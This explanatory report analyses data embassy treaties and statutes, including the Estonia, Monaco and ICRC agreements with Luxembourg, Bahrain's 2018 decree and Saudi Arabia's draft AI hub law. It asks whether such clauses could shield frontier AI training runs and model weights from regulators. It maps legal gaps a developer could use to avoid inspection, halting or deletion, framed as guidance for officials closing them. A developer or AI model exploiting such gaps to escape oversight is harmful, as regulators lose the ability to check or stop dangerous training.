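# Data embassies, special zones and diplomatic immunity: could they put frontier AI compute beyond oversight?

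## What is being overseen, and what a data embassy is

A data embassy, or digital embassy, is all or part of a data centre in one country that a treaty or statute shields from that country's authorities or places under another country's law. The host state is the country where the facility stands, and the guest state is the country whose data or equipment it holds or whose law applies there. Estonia set up the first data embassy, in Luxembourg, to keep a safe copy of government records abroad.

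Since then the idea has moved from backups towards artificial intelligence. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) defines a digital embassy as something that can hold a guest's computing work as well as its data, and the guest may be an organisation or a country. Digital embassies are also now sold commercially. Nagraj (2026), in *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*, reported that the technology company Oracle was offering them while it expanded in the Gulf. According to *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, an analysis from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the region, American technology firms are considering moving part of their computing abroad, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want the business.

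Suppose a country requires anyone who trains a very large AI model to notify a regulator. Under a treaty, a foreign government leases a hall full of AI chips on the edge of the country's capital. The hall's electricity use has tripled in two months, but the regulator has received no notification. It sends officers to find out what the operator is training. The operator's representative shows them a clause of the treaty at the gate and turns them away.

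The hall is imaginary, but clauses of this kind exist. Luxembourg accepted one in a 2022 agreement with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). *Inviolability in the digital era* (Raab-Gray and Marelli, 2025) analyses the agreement from inside the ICRC. No official of Luxembourg, "whether administrative, judicial, military or police", may enter the ICRC's data centre without prior approval from its representative. The agreement presumes approval only in a fire or another emergency that needs immediate protective measures and could endanger safety. The ICRC wants to protect data such as the medical records of people caught in wars, and nobody suspects it of secretly training AI models. Still, an officer kept out by such a clause cannot tell whether a data centre holds medical records or something else.

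### A run, a file, and what an overseer may want

A frontier AI model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called the model weights. Before training, these numbers are more or less random and the model is useless. During training, chips run a batch of data through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired output, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times, often across thousands of chips and for weeks or months. The whole computation is called a training run. "Compute" means the chips and the computing work they do. Engineers measure a run's compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and some laws attach duties to runs above a set number of FLOP. The finished weights are stored as a set of files, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training.

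The run and the files pose quite different problems for an overseer. A large run lasts for weeks and uses a lot of power, so outsiders may notice it and have time to intervene. Files draw almost no power and can leave the building through a network cable, and deleting one copy does not affect the others. Stopping a run late may still leave a usable model, because developers usually save the unfinished weights at intervals.

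The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) sorts these arrangements into four tiers: backup of critical data, the ability to restart state systems from abroad, the ability to keep public services running from abroad, and access to computing or AI capacity that a state cannot build at home. The institute reserves "data embassy" for the first tier, the only one it regards as relatively well established, and uses "digital embassy" for the broader category. A large training run would need a fourth-tier site, but even a first-tier site could store a model's weights, since they are just files.

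An overseer may want any of four things, and a treaty can grant or withhold each separately. The first is information about how much compute a run uses, what the model is for, and which tests the developer has done. A regulator can often get this without a visit, by demanding a declaration or questioning the staff. The second is entry, which lets the overseer check whether the declaration is true by counting chips or examining logs. The third is the power to stop a run, which requires both an order and a means of making the operator obey it. The fourth is control of copies, which means knowing where the weights are and being able to prevent their removal or compel their deletion.

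The ICRC agreement touches all four, which makes it a useful example even though its purpose is humanitarian. Raab-Gray and Marelli describe a limited immunity under which Luxembourg cannot require the staff of outside service providers to disclose what they learn while working for the ICRC. The agreement also bars entry to the premises. Luxembourg must not interfere with the ICRC's archives, which here include data and servers, whether by executive, administrative, judicial or legislative action or "by cyber means". An order to switch the servers off would very likely count as interference, and so would covertly inspecting them through the network. Copies are also protected because the archives are inviolable "wherever located". Raab-Gray and Marelli read this as covering data held by a cloud company, provided that the ICRC keeps some control over it. An AI developer with a similar clause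 could argue that its model weights remain protected after they leave the data centre, though it is unclear whether a company's model could properly be called an "archive".

### Making rules and enforcing them

Lawyers divide a state's jurisdiction, or legal authority, into three parts. Ryngaert (2015), in *The concept of jurisdiction in international law*, describes jurisdiction to prescribe as the power to make law applicable to persons and activities, and jurisdiction to enforce as the power to compel compliance or punish its absence. The third part, jurisdiction to adjudicate, concerns the reach of the courts. The limits on enforcement are much stricter than those on prescription. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not enforce its law outside its territory unless custom or a treaty permits it. This holds even where the state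 was entitled to make that law for people abroad.

The hall is on the regulator's own soil, where both powers would ordinarily be complete. A state has jurisdiction in principle over all persons, property and activities in its territory (Oxman, 2007, *Jurisdiction of States*). The treaty makes the hall inviolable, which bars the host's authorities from entry, search or seizure there and obliges the host to protect the place. This removes a means of enforcing the notification law, but the law still applies. An operator who fails to notify is in breach, and the regulator may say so, complain to the guest government, or act against people and property outside the protected site that have no protection of their own.

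Diplomatic law, from which the drafters of data embassies borrow, has the same structure, in that the host's law applies to people whom the host cannot search. Under Article 22 of the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961), the host's agents may not enter a mission's premises without the consent of its head. Under Article 41, everyone who enjoys diplomatic privileges must respect the host's laws and regulations.

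A dispute from the drafting of that treaty closely resembles the problem of the chip hall. Denza recounts in *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, a 2009 note for the United Nations, that in 1961 only technologically advanced states ran wireless transmitters in their embassies. Other states feared that embassies would use this equipment, in rooms the host could not control, to broadcast propaganda or break international telecommunications rules. They won a committee vote for an amendment that required the host's consent to a transmitter and "proper arrangements" for its use under local law. In the plenary session, the delegates kept the consent requirement but dropped the one for "proper arrangements", which might have implied a right of inspection. A host could refuse a transmitter, but once it had agreed to one, it had no right to enter and inspect how the embassy used it. A state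 considering whether to admit a hall of AI chips likewise has the most bargaining power before it consents.

The host's law does not always continue to apply, however. Oxman describes immunity as an exception to "at least the enforcement and judicial jurisdiction" of other states, so it may extend further, and under some instruments it does. The ICRC applies its own data protection rules in Luxembourg in place of the European Union's. Bahrain has gone further with a statute that, according to the World Economic Forum, lets foreign jurisdictions apply their own laws to designated cloud environments. The definition of a data embassy therefore covers two separate features. A facility may be closed to the host's officers, which affects enforcement, or it may be under foreign law, which affects prescription, and a given text may provide for either or both.

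A treaty that does both can leave a gap that neither government intended. The host's officers are not allowed to enter. The guest's law applies inside, but that does not necessarily allow the guest's officers to act there, because, as Oxman notes, a state may not perform a governmental act on another state's territory without its consent. Unless the treaty gives this consent, no public authority has a right to enter the data hall and compel anything. The guest would have to act from its own territory, through whatever leverage it has over the operator.

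### Inviolability is not immunity

Immunity is exemption from legal process, such as a lawsuit or a court order. Officials and vendors often use "immune" and "inviolable" as synonyms, but Raab-Gray and Marelli distinguish the terms in two ways, both of which matter when inspectors seek to enter a facility.

Inviolability applies even without the connection to legal proceedings that immunity requires. It would therefore bar a routine safety inspection of the hall that no court had ordered and that led to no case. With immunity alone, the hall's operator could resist a lawsuit or a warrant but would have a weaker basis for refusing such an inspection.

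The other difference is that immunity only obliges the host to refrain from certain acts, while inviolability also obliges it to provide protection. Where Luxembourg itself provides the ICRC's data centre, it must guard the centre against intrusion and damage as well as it guards its own. The host government might therefore have to pay for police to protect a data centre that its own regulator may not enter.

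A treaty's wording does not reliably show whether it grants immunity or inviolability. Article 22 of the Vienna Convention makes a mission's property "immune from search, requisition, attachment or execution", and agreements with international organisations use similar language, but Raab-Gray and Marelli consider such clauses better understood as inviolability. What a clause forbids is a better guide than the noun it uses. Waivers need the same careful reading. Under Article 32 of the Vienna Convention, a state that lets its diplomat face a civil suit must give a separate waiver before the judgment can be executed. By analogy, an operator's agreement to appear in court would not give officials permission to enter the data hall.

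### Three arrangements that look alike

Data embassies, special economic zones and diplomatic premises are all places where the ordinary rules do not fully apply. They differ in who grants that status and in what the host country gives up.

| Arrangement | Who grants the status | Who benefits | What the host gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data embassy | The host state, by treaty with the guest state or by its own statute | The guest state; under some newer frameworks, companies and other organisations | Whatever the text specifies: entry, search and seizure, the application of its own law, or both |
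| Special economic zone | The host state, by its own law | Businesses that operate in the zone | Certain taxes, customs duties or business rules; it keeps sovereignty and, unless its law provides otherwise, the right to enter and inspect |
| Diplomatic premises | The Vienna Convention, once the host has consented to the mission | The foreign state's mission | Entry without the consent of the head of mission; search, requisition, attachment and execution |

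The word "embassy" suggests that a data embassy is a kind of diplomatic mission. Jovan Kurbalija, who writes on digital diplomacy, rejects this in Digital Watch's *Rethinking the digital embassy concept* because a protected data vault does not represent a country, negotiate for it or engage with the host society. The Tony Blair Institute also places data embassies outside existing diplomatic law and says their protection comes from individually negotiated agreements. If that is right, a site has only the protection its own agreement gives it, and the Vienna Convention adds none. In practice, this affects when host officers may enter. According to Denza, they may not enter a mission without consent, even in an emergency or in response to abuse. The ICRC's data centre in Luxembourg, by contrast, is open to them in a fire.

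A data embassy's protection also depends on whether it rests on a treaty or a statute. According to the World Economic Forum, a treaty offers strong, diplomatic-style protection, while a statute is quicker to put in place. A host can normally amend its own statute without asking the guest, so a company that relies on one is less securely protected. The forum favours digital embassies but warns that weak or incomplete laws can create loopholes that others will exploit.

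### Four overseers, two objects

Whether a data embassy could put advanced AI beyond oversight depends on what is being overseen, either a training run or a set of stored weights, and on who is overseeing it. Several states can have jurisdiction over the same activity at once, so a barrier that stops one may not stop another. The grid below gives the usual starting position for a site that is closed to the host state's officers.

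| Overseer | A training run | Stored weights |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | Its law normally applies, but its officers may not enter to check or halt the run | It may not search the site for the files or seize them there |
| Guest state | It can demand records from its own companies and order them to stop; its officers need the host's consent to act on site | It can order its own companies to surrender or delete their copies |
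| Third state | It can make rules for its own nationals and companies, but may not send officers | It can seize unprotected copies that reach its territory |
| International inspectors | They may enter only if the states concerned have agreed to admit them | The same, and a search of one site cannot show that no copy exists elsewhere |

The answer can differ from one cell to the next. A clause that keeps information from the host's regulator may leave the guest's regulator fully informed. Supporters of data embassies rely on this, and the World Economic Forum presents them as a way for a government to keep control and accountability over work it hosts abroad. If the guest state has strict AI rules and firm control over the operator, embassy status could extend oversight to a place it would not otherwise reach. If the guest has no such rules, or is itself the developer, the same clause shields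 the run from oversight. The position of third states is less certain when they try to investigate remotely. Ryngaert considers it unsettled whether the ban on enforcement abroad covers remote searches of foreign computers, though searches without the territorial state's consent seem to him to be in tension with it.

An official judging a proposed site can start with the legal texts, because the host's row of the grid depends on which instrument applies. The treaties already in force come first, then the newer frameworks, where it is less clear whether a company or an AI workload qualifies at all. If the operator appeals to diplomatic law to claim more than its text grants, that claim needs to be tested separately. The next step is to calculate whether the site is big enough for a training run, because if it isn't, legal protection covers at most the files stored there. Only then is it worth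 finding out which other governments have leverage over the operator, its staff or its chips, and how earlier zones and havens fared under pressure from outside states. The inspectors' row stays empty until the hosting agreement includes inspection rights, methods for verifying what a closed site is doing, and an agreed response if the operator refuses.

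## Reading the data embassy treaties already in force

In spring 2007, cyberattacks disrupted the websites of Estonia's government, banks and newspapers. The country keeps its land, population and business registers in electronic form, and an attacker who destroyed them could leave the state unable to prove who owns a house or who is a citizen. A copy abroad would survive even if Estonia lost every server at home. Thierry Ewert, of the legal service of Luxembourg's foreign ministry, told a parliamentary committee in 2022 that Estonia had mainly feared a Russian cyberattack. The minutes are in Asselborn's *Projet de loi 7957* (2022), the file on a later agreement with Monaco. A factsheet from e-Estonia, which promotes the country's digital government, lists the ten sets of records that Estonia selected for backup, including the land and population registers, the court files and the official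 gazette.

Estonia and Luxembourg signed their ten-article agreement in June 2017, and the Luxembourg parliament approved it by 58 votes to 2. The parliament's file, the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi 7185* (2017), contains the official text and the government's explanation of the main clauses, so a reader can compare the treaty's wording with how one of the parties understood it.

### What the agreement protects

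The later articles protect only what fits the definitions in Article 1. The "premises" are a dedicated space that Luxembourg provides for hosting Estonian data, information systems and equipment. "Equipment and licences" are assets that Estonia owns and uses to store data and information systems. "Data and information systems" are assets that Estonia stores on that equipment. Estonia must therefore own the machines and do the storing itself for the protections to apply.

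The definition of equipment ends with the words "which will be agreed upon by the competent authorities of the Parties". It is ambiguous whether the authorities must agree on the machines or the data, but it is probably the machines, since similar words in Luxembourg's later agreements refer more clearly to the equipment. Luxembourg's authority for this purpose is its state IT centre, the CTIE. The need for its agreement gives Luxembourg its best chance to control what goes into the hall, because AI chips would stand out on a list of storage servers and the CTIE could refuse them.

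Article 3 makes the premises inviolable. Its entry clause, which Luxembourg reused five years later for the ICRC, presumes approval to enter in an emergency. An official could argue that a dangerous training run is such an emergency, because the clause does not limit the danger to the building. An arbitrator would probably reject that argument unless the harm was imminent. The drafters' one example was a fire, and a flood or a gas leak is much more like a fire than a computation whose harm, if any, might come months later and somewhere else. Even if the argument succeeded, it would justify entry for protective measures, which need not include reading the files.

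Article 4 requires Luxembourg to guard the space. The government read this as requiring physical security to NATO standards. Article 5 gives the equipment "immunity from every form of legal process", so a Luxembourg court could not seize the servers to pay a debt or to secure evidence.

Article 6 matters most for model weights. It classes all data and information systems that Estonia stores in the premises as Estonian archives and makes them inviolable. Estonia may encrypt its official communications however it likes and send them by diplomatic courier. A broader rule, which omits the word "official", bars censorship or restriction of any communication of the premises and extends to storage devices. If model weights were stored there, Luxembourg could not open a disk on its way out, and an export restriction on sending the weights by cable would arguably breach the agreement.

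A parliamentary committee in Luxembourg heard in 2017 that the site would have no internet connection, which would make it harder to steal or send files remotely. The agreement contains no such condition, however, and Estonia planned more than isolated storage. The e-Estonia factsheet describes real-time copying as a possibility for some registers, and a second phase in which some databases would run live from Luxembourg.

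The agreement gives no individual immunity, as the Chambre des Députés file explicitly states. Luxembourg could therefore question a technician who lives in the country, or fine one who broke a notification law, as long as its officers did not enter the data hall. Estonia might object that questions about the files breach the confidentiality of its archives. Estonian civil servants might also claim the ordinary state immunity for official acts, which does not depend on this agreement. An engineer employed by a private developer would have a much weaker claim to that immunity.

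### What Luxembourg kept, and what it cannot check

The Luxembourg government told parliament that the data centre is not an embassy, legally or diplomatically, and that the Vienna Convention does not apply to it. The agreement's privileges draw heavily on the convention, and its preamble invokes the convention's "spirit" but also calls the convention "not sufficient" for hosting data. An operator therefore cannot use diplomatic law to fill gaps in the agreement, except where the agreement itself borrows from that law, as Article 6 does for communications.

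Article 8 puts the agreement under international and European Union law, supplemented "where applicable" by the law of Luxembourg. On a narrow reading, this only settles which law a tribunal would use to interpret the agreement. The parliamentary committee that examined the agreement read the clause more broadly, as allowing Luxembourg's tax rules to apply to the site without the agreement having to list them. The choice between these readings has limited effect, because nothing else in the agreement exempts the site from Luxembourg or EU law in general. If EU law required developers to notify large training runs, a developer at the site would have the same duty as one in an ordinary data centre. The host and the guest would share that law because both belong to the EU. If the guest were from outside the EU, the host might be the only one with such a rule.

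Article 7 forbids any use of the premises that is incompatible with the agreement's purpose or with other rules of international law. No article states that purpose explicitly, so readers have to infer it from the title, preamble and definitions, which all concern hosting Estonian data and information systems. The committee read Article 7 strictly and wrote in its report that the centre could serve no other purposes. Estonia would breach the agreement if it used the centre for anything else.

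It is hard to see how Luxembourg would find out. The treaty does not require Estonia to declare what it runs, keep logs for the host or answer the host's questions, and it gives Luxembourg no right of inspection. Once Luxembourg has agreed to the equipment, it knows what a landlord knows. This may be quite a lot, since a landlord that supplies the electricity can notice when a tenant's consumption triples. A separate lease sets the cost and other obligations, and it may limit power or floor space where the treaty does not. An official reviewing such a site should ask for the lease as well as the treaty, and may have to get it from a different ministry. When members of parliament asked Ewert what the Estonian and Monegasque sites cost, he could not answer because he did not know the terms of the leases.

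If Luxembourg suspected a breach, it would first have to try negotiation or some other agreed method, and could then request arbitration. Each government has two months to appoint an arbitrator, and the two arbitrators choose a president from a third country. If the tribunal is still incomplete three months after the request, either side may ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make the missing appointments. The tribunal's decision is final and binding. But a government that wanted to delay could keep the tribunal from forming for those three months, and a training run may take no longer than that. The tribunal adopts its own rules of procedure, so it might order a halt to the training run while it heard the case, although the agreement doesn't expressly give it that power.

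Luxembourg could also end the agreement on 24 months' notice, but a developer could finish several training runs in that time. Even after termination, Article 10 allows Luxembourg to hand the archives and equipment only to Estonia's representative, so a host that ended such an agreement over a suspect model would have to return the weights without inspecting them. Suspension could be faster, since general treaty law lets a state suspend a treaty after a material breach by the other side. However, Luxembourg would need evidence of the breach, most of which would be inside the hall.

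### How the agreements with Monaco and the ICRC differ

Monaco signed its agreement with Luxembourg in July 2021. It was worried about natural disasters and wanted a site at least 150 kilometres from home. Luxembourg's Council of State, which gives opinions on bills, found Monaco's agreement similar to Estonia's but much more detailed. The ICRC agreement followed in June 2022 and has been in force since September 2023. Its text is in Asselborn's *Projet de loi 8093* (2022).

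| | Estonia (2017) | Monaco (2021) | ICRC (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity in the definitions | Storage | Storage and hosting | Storage and processing |
| Location | Space that Luxembourg provides | Space that Luxembourg provides | Space that Luxembourg provides, or that the ICRC rents from a local company |
| Protected data | Data that Estonia stores on site | Data that Monaco, or an entity it designates, stores on site | Data that the ICRC owns, uses or holds, wherever located |
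| Limit on use | No use incompatible with the purpose | Use only for the agreed purpose | No separate clause; a duty to help prevent abuse of privileges |
| Immunity for people | None | None | Staff and outside experts, for official acts |
| Handling of disputes | Negotiation, then arbitration | Joint commission, then arbitration | Negotiation, then arbitration |

The ICRC text comes closest of the three to describing AI work. According to Raab-Gray and Marelli, its definitions follow the Estonian ones but change "stored" to "stored and processed". It also lists virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share physical hardware. Training a model is processing, so the machines and software for a training run would easily fit this wording.

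The ICRC may also rent space from a commercial provider, which weakens one of the host's controls. The CTIE has to agree to the equipment only where Luxembourg provides the data centre, so the ICRC can install servers in a rented hall without agreeing a list with anyone. Raab-Gray and Marelli read the equipment clause as covering rented machines as well as owned ones, and they argue that control is a better test than ownership for deciding which assets the agreement protects.

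They also interpret "data" to include metadata, such as records of who opened which files. The logs that an inspector would use to reconstruct a training run would then be as inviolable as the weights. A company that obtained such a clause could withhold both the model and the evidence of how it was made.

The guest's identity keeps these broad terms in check. Article 20 requires the agreement to be interpreted in light of its main aims, which are to let the ICRC carry out its mandate and its humanitarian programmes. Under Article 19, the ICRC must cooperate with the authorities to prevent abuse, though it alone decides whether to waive an immunity. Either side can end the agreement on six months' notice, a quarter of the Estonian period. These limits work reasonably well for an organisation with a single, well-known mission. If a drafter copied the definitions for a guest with commercial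 interests, the terms would be just as broad, but no such mission would restrain their use.

Monaco's agreement does not mention processing, but it restricts access to the site more than Estonia's does. Luxembourg must treat equipment in transit to the data hall like a diplomatic bag, so its customs officers would have trouble opening a crate to count the chips. Its officials may not seize the data or equipment remotely. The ban on entry also covers foreign officials, and Luxembourg must keep out everyone the agreement does not admit, so it could not let in international inspectors on its own authority. The emergency exception is also narrower than Estonia's. It applies only when someone must enter to protect the premises, so a training run that threatened people elsewhere would not qualify.

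In return, Luxembourg gets a joint commission of the two governments, which the Estonian text lacks. The commission meets once a year, or whenever either side requests it over a difficulty in applying the agreement. In a dispute, the parties must give it all useful information. Luxembourg could use the commission to ask about a jump in power use, and Monaco could not simply ignore the question. The commission has no right to enter the hall or verify the answers, but of the three agreements, this one gives the host the most direct way to get an explanation.

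### A private training run on Estonia's racks

Suppose Estonia installs AI chips in its Luxembourg hall and lets a private developer train a model on them, and Luxembourg's regulator wants to intervene. Does the 2017 agreement protect the training run? Raab-Gray and Marelli explain, in discussing the ICRC text, that a treaty's terms take their ordinary meaning, read in good faith and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Both governments could use that rule to argue opposite sides.

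Estonia's lawyers would argue that the treaty protects an AI training run in its data embassy. Article 3 protects the premises regardless of what happens there. Article 5 treats equipment that Estonia puts there to operate the data centre as Estonian assets, immune from legal process, which would cover chips that Estonia owns and installed itself. Article 6 would cover the model's weights, because it applies to "all" data that Estonia stores in the premises, whether or not Estonia created the data or needs them for governing. Training involves storage because a run saves unfinished weights at intervals.

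If Luxembourg replied that the agreement covers only storage, Estonia could point to the phrase "information systems", since a system is something that runs. Estonia also announced that it planned to run live databases from the site, which involves processing data as well as storing it. It would be odd if the agreement protected the population register as a backup but stopped protecting it when someone looked up an address.

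Luxembourg's lawyers would answer that the premises exist to host "Estonian" data, and that a company's model is not Estonian merely because it sits on a government server. If the developer's own staff start the run and save the files, the developer is storing them, and Article 6 covers only what "the Republic of Estonia" stores. The chips are also hard to bring under the treaty, because it protects only equipment for storage that the two authorities have agreed upon, and the CTIE never agreed to a training cluster.

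They would also cite the ICRC agreement as proof that Luxembourg writes "processed" when it means to protect processing. This point is weaker than it looks, because Luxembourg made that agreement five years later with a different party, and the extra word may only have clarified what everyone already assumed.

Their best evidence of intention comes from the committee's October 2017 meeting. According to the minutes in the Chambre des Députés file, private companies cannot have the privilege. The minutes print "privilège d'unité", which makes little sense and is almost certainly a slip for "immunité". The remark fits the strict view of Article 7 that the committee took in its report. But it came after the signing and records only one party's understanding, so a tribunal need not give it much weight against Estonia.

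Luxembourg has the stronger argument about the chips and the files. Training a company's model has little to do with keeping a state's records safe, and the training run would very probably breach Article 7. Estonia's case would be weaker still if the developer owned the chips. It would be stronger if the model were Estonia's own, for example one that its ministries trained on the registers to answer citizens' questions. The data would then be Estonian and Estonia would be storing it, so Luxembourg could rely only on the distinction between storage and processing and on its right to agree on the equipment.

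Estonia is right, however, that the room is inviolable, and nothing in Article 3 ends that protection if Estonia misuses the premises. Luxembourg could be correct that the chips have no immunity and that the weights are not archives, and still have no lawful way to enter the room and seize either. Its quickest remedies would be against the developer's staff, offices and bank accounts outside the room.

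The same developer would have a stronger case under Monaco's agreement. Article 1 defines the "Principality of Monaco" to include any entity that it designates. If Monaco designated an AI company, the company's files would count as files stored by "Monaco", and its chips would count as belonging to "Monaco". The drafters probably had public agencies and IT contractors in mind, since the preamble describes the data as those Monaco holds in exercising its sovereign powers. The CTIE must also agree to the equipment. But a preamble is a weak basis for narrowing a definition, so an official who finds "entities designated by" the guest state in a draft should ask which entities it covers.

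With the ICRC text, the difficulty would be the purpose rather than the wording, because a training run is plainly processing. The ICRC would have to explain why it was training a model for a company and how that related to protecting people in wars.

### The guest as overseer

Even if an agreement did cover a run, the guest state could still oversee it. Mando Rachovitsa, of the University of Nottingham, makes a similar argument in a 2026 paper on the Estonian agreement, described in Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026). She challenges the assumption that a state can exercise sovereignty effectively only on its own territory. In her account, Estonia keeps sovereign control of its data centre through a unique treaty regime, and governments can use carefully tailored law and new technology to do the same elsewhere. She also examines what third states owe the site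 under diplomatic law, the law of armed conflict and the principle of sovereignty, and identifies legal concerns about putting the model into practice.

Rachovitsa considers that the 2017 agreement assigns "diplomatic status" to the data centre. This is compatible with the Luxembourg government's statement that the centre is not an embassy if the status comes entirely from the agreement, which can grant the centre diplomatic-style treatment without making it a diplomatic mission. The source of the status matters more for other countries, because a treaty between two states does not by itself bind a third. Ewert could promise members of parliament that Luxembourg would never approve a third country's request for access to the data, but he could not rule out further attempts by that country to get it.

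Rachovitsa's defence is persuasive for government registers. Estonia has every reason to look after its own records, and its citizens can complain to Estonian courts if it does not. But the guest state's control over a private training run is a safeguard only to the extent that the state is willing to use it, and a government that was the developer's customer or partner would have an interest in the run's success.

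The agreements also differ in how far they help a guest state that wants to enforce its rules on site. Estonia's agreement requires Luxembourg to give access to Estonia's authorised representative. That person could presumably be an AI inspector, but it is unclear whether the right to enter includes a right to question people or seize disks on another state's territory. Monaco's agreement goes further by expressly admitting representatives of the Monegasque judicial authority. If a judge in Monaco ordered a search of the data hall, the court's officers could at least enter it.

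## Checking whether companies and AI workloads qualify under newer frameworks

Estonia sought a host country because it feared losing its registers, but most of the newer frameworks come from countries that want to host others' data. *Data embassies* (Nighat, 2026) calls Bahrain and Saudi Arabia "sovereignty-sellers", which hope to gain money and influence by housing other countries' data. A seller with many customers has good reason to prefer a statute to a treaty, because each treaty has to be negotiated separately and a company cannot sign one, while a statute can cover anyone who meets its definitions.

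What guests want to house has also changed, which the Tony Blair Institute attributes to governments' growing use of AI. AI needs more chips and electricity than most states can pay for. Several guests could pool their demand in one host, which might then attract data centres that its own market would never justify. Only a few nations have formal agreements today, but Davison (2026), in *Boom in data embassies predicted as nations combat 'digital bullseye' risk*, reported a forecast by the research firm Gartner that at least 15% of nations in volatile regions will have one by 2029.

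The term "data embassy" may appear in a statute, a bill, a press release or a sales brochure. In each case, an official needs to know whether a private developer can benefit from the arrangement, whether it covers AI training, and which government is answerable for what happens on the site. Of the frameworks in this section, only Bahrain's is a statute in force.

### Bahrain's decree of 2018

Bahrain's king issued the decree in November 2018. Lexis Middle East's *Bahrain* (2019) described it as aimed at international cloud providers, which had become interested in the country after Amazon Web Services launched there. The Ministry of Legal Affairs' English translation, *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (2018), has six short sections and does not contain the words "embassy", "immunity" or "inviolable". Lawyers have still used such words for it, as in Al Tamimi & Company's commentary *Diplomatic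 immunity for data*.

Bahrain's decree changes which country's law and courts govern "customer content". If a foreign customer rents cloud computing in a designated Bahraini data centre, its content falls under the exclusive jurisdiction of the courts and authorities of its home state. Bahrain's cabinet designates both the data centres and the foreign states by regulation. An official needs that regulation as well as the decree, because the decree doesn't cover customers from states that are not on the list.

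A private developer can qualify, because a "foreign party" is any entity, including a private company, that validly exists under the law of a designated state. But it must be the customer of a provider that sells cloud services to the public. A company that trained models only for itself, in its own data hall, would be neither a customer nor such a provider. If the customer and the provider belong to the same group, the official should check whether the provider has other customers.

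Training is partly covered. If a developer from a designated state rents several thousand chips in Bahrain, its training code and dataset are content, because the customer transfers them to the provider for use in the service. The definition also includes "computational results" that the customer derives from the service, which easily covers model weights. A Bahraini court could not, on its own authority, order the developer to disclose the weights.

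The building, the chips, the electricity and the provider remain under Bahraini law. The decree does not stop Bahraini inspectors from entering the data hall to count the chips and read the electricity meter, although they could not make anyone open the files. Bahrain could probably also require providers to report any customer that rents more than a certain amount of compute, because the number of chips rented is neither something the customer transferred to the provider nor a result the customer computed.

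An order to halt the run is harder to classify. Bahrain would say the order concerns the provider's service. The developer would reply that stopping the software interferes with its content, over which Bahrain has given up jurisdiction. I doubt a court would find this easy, so a regulator that wants the power to halt a run should write it into the provider's licence before the provider takes any customers.

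The answerable government is that of the state where the customer is "domiciled, constituted or established". A company that incorporates in one country and is run from another can meet these criteria in different states, and the decree does not rank them. The decree allows the foreign state to issue orders but does not require it to.

If a home state wants to act, its courts and authorities can issue binding orders to a provider in Bahrain, and Bahrain must enforce them on request. This is the best existing example of a data embassy law that extends a government's oversight abroad. However, Bahrain must enforce only orders that are final and beyond appeal, and a developer could finish a training run while an appeal was pending. The decree lists orders concerning access, disclosure, preservation and integrity, but not deletion, so Bahrain's help with deleting a dangerous model would depend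 on its separate law on computer crime. The provider must also send the Attorney General a copy of any foreign order it receives, so a foreign regulator cannot keep its investigation secret from Bahrain.

The cabinet can remove a state or a data centre from the list, but the old rules continue to apply for 120 days after the removal takes effect. That is long enough to complete many training runs and far longer than it takes to copy a model's weights elsewhere.

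### Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law

Saudi Arabia's technology regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation in April 2025. It would create private, extended and virtual "hubs", each a data centre or a physically separate part of one. Private hubs are for countries, while CST (2025) said the extended and virtual hubs target "major AI and Cloud Computing companies".

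Saudi Arabia's hub law is not in force. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a law firm's guide, recorded in May 2026 that the kingdom had not enacted it. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026), published in July, lists nine new Saudi instruments on AI and data, but not the hub law. No report of its enactment had appeared by early December. An operator who cites the law is therefore relying on a proposal, though the kingdom could still sign a treaty with a particular guest country before enacting it.

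The table combines four law firms' summaries of the ten-page draft, written during the consultation: Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025), Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law*, Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) and CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025).

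| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The guest government | An approved operator, which may be a private company | An approved provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia |
| Users | The guest government only | The operator itself or its subscribers | The provider's customers |
| Law and courts | The guest's law; the treaty would presumably settle which courts | The guest's law; the treaty would presumably settle which courts | For customer content, the law and courts of the approved foreign state where the customer is domiciled or incorporated |
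| Treaty needed? | Yes | Yes, plus an agreement with the operator | No |
| Immunity | For staff, premises, communications, data and technology, within limits set by the treaty | Unclear | None |
| What the kingdom may still do | Enter in an emergency; terminate | Probably the same; apply Saudi law to the operator outside the hub | Act against harmful hosting or processing; cancel its approval |
| After termination | Protection continues for the period in the treaty | Protection continues for the period in the treaty | Protection continues for 120 days, or longer if the notice allows |

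The firms disagree about the last row. Al Tamimi & Company apply the 120 days only to virtual hubs and leave the other two kinds to their treaties, as the table does. Pinsent Masons describe the period as applying whenever a hub arrangement ends. Treaty drafters can avoid the question by specifying a period. For a site with AI chips, it should be short, at least for computing, because a guest may need months to move its records but doesn't need to keep training models during that time.

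### Which hub a developer could use

A private hub serves the guest government alone, so a developer could enter only as that government's contractor. The extended hub suits developers better. According to Clyde & Co, its operator may host "for itself", which would allow a company to train its own model. O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*, reads the category more narrowly, as a site an operator runs on behalf of a guest country. CST's announcement supports the wider reading because it describes extended hubs as a product for companies.

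The most important question the draft leaves open is whether that company would have immunity. CMS found that the draft only hints at similar privileges for extended hubs. In Al Tamimi & Company's summary, the provisions on private hubs also apply to extended hubs "unless otherwise agreed". If that is accurate, a company could obtain diplomatic-style protection for a commercial training run simply because the treaty did not exclude it. The host's negotiators should therefore list the privileges that an extended hub does not get.

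A virtual hub resembles Bahrain's scheme. The content is subject to foreign jurisdiction, but the provider is a Saudi company with no immunity. Foreign authorities could issue orders about the content, and O'Connell expects Saudi authorities to help enforce them once they are final.

### Whether the draft covers training

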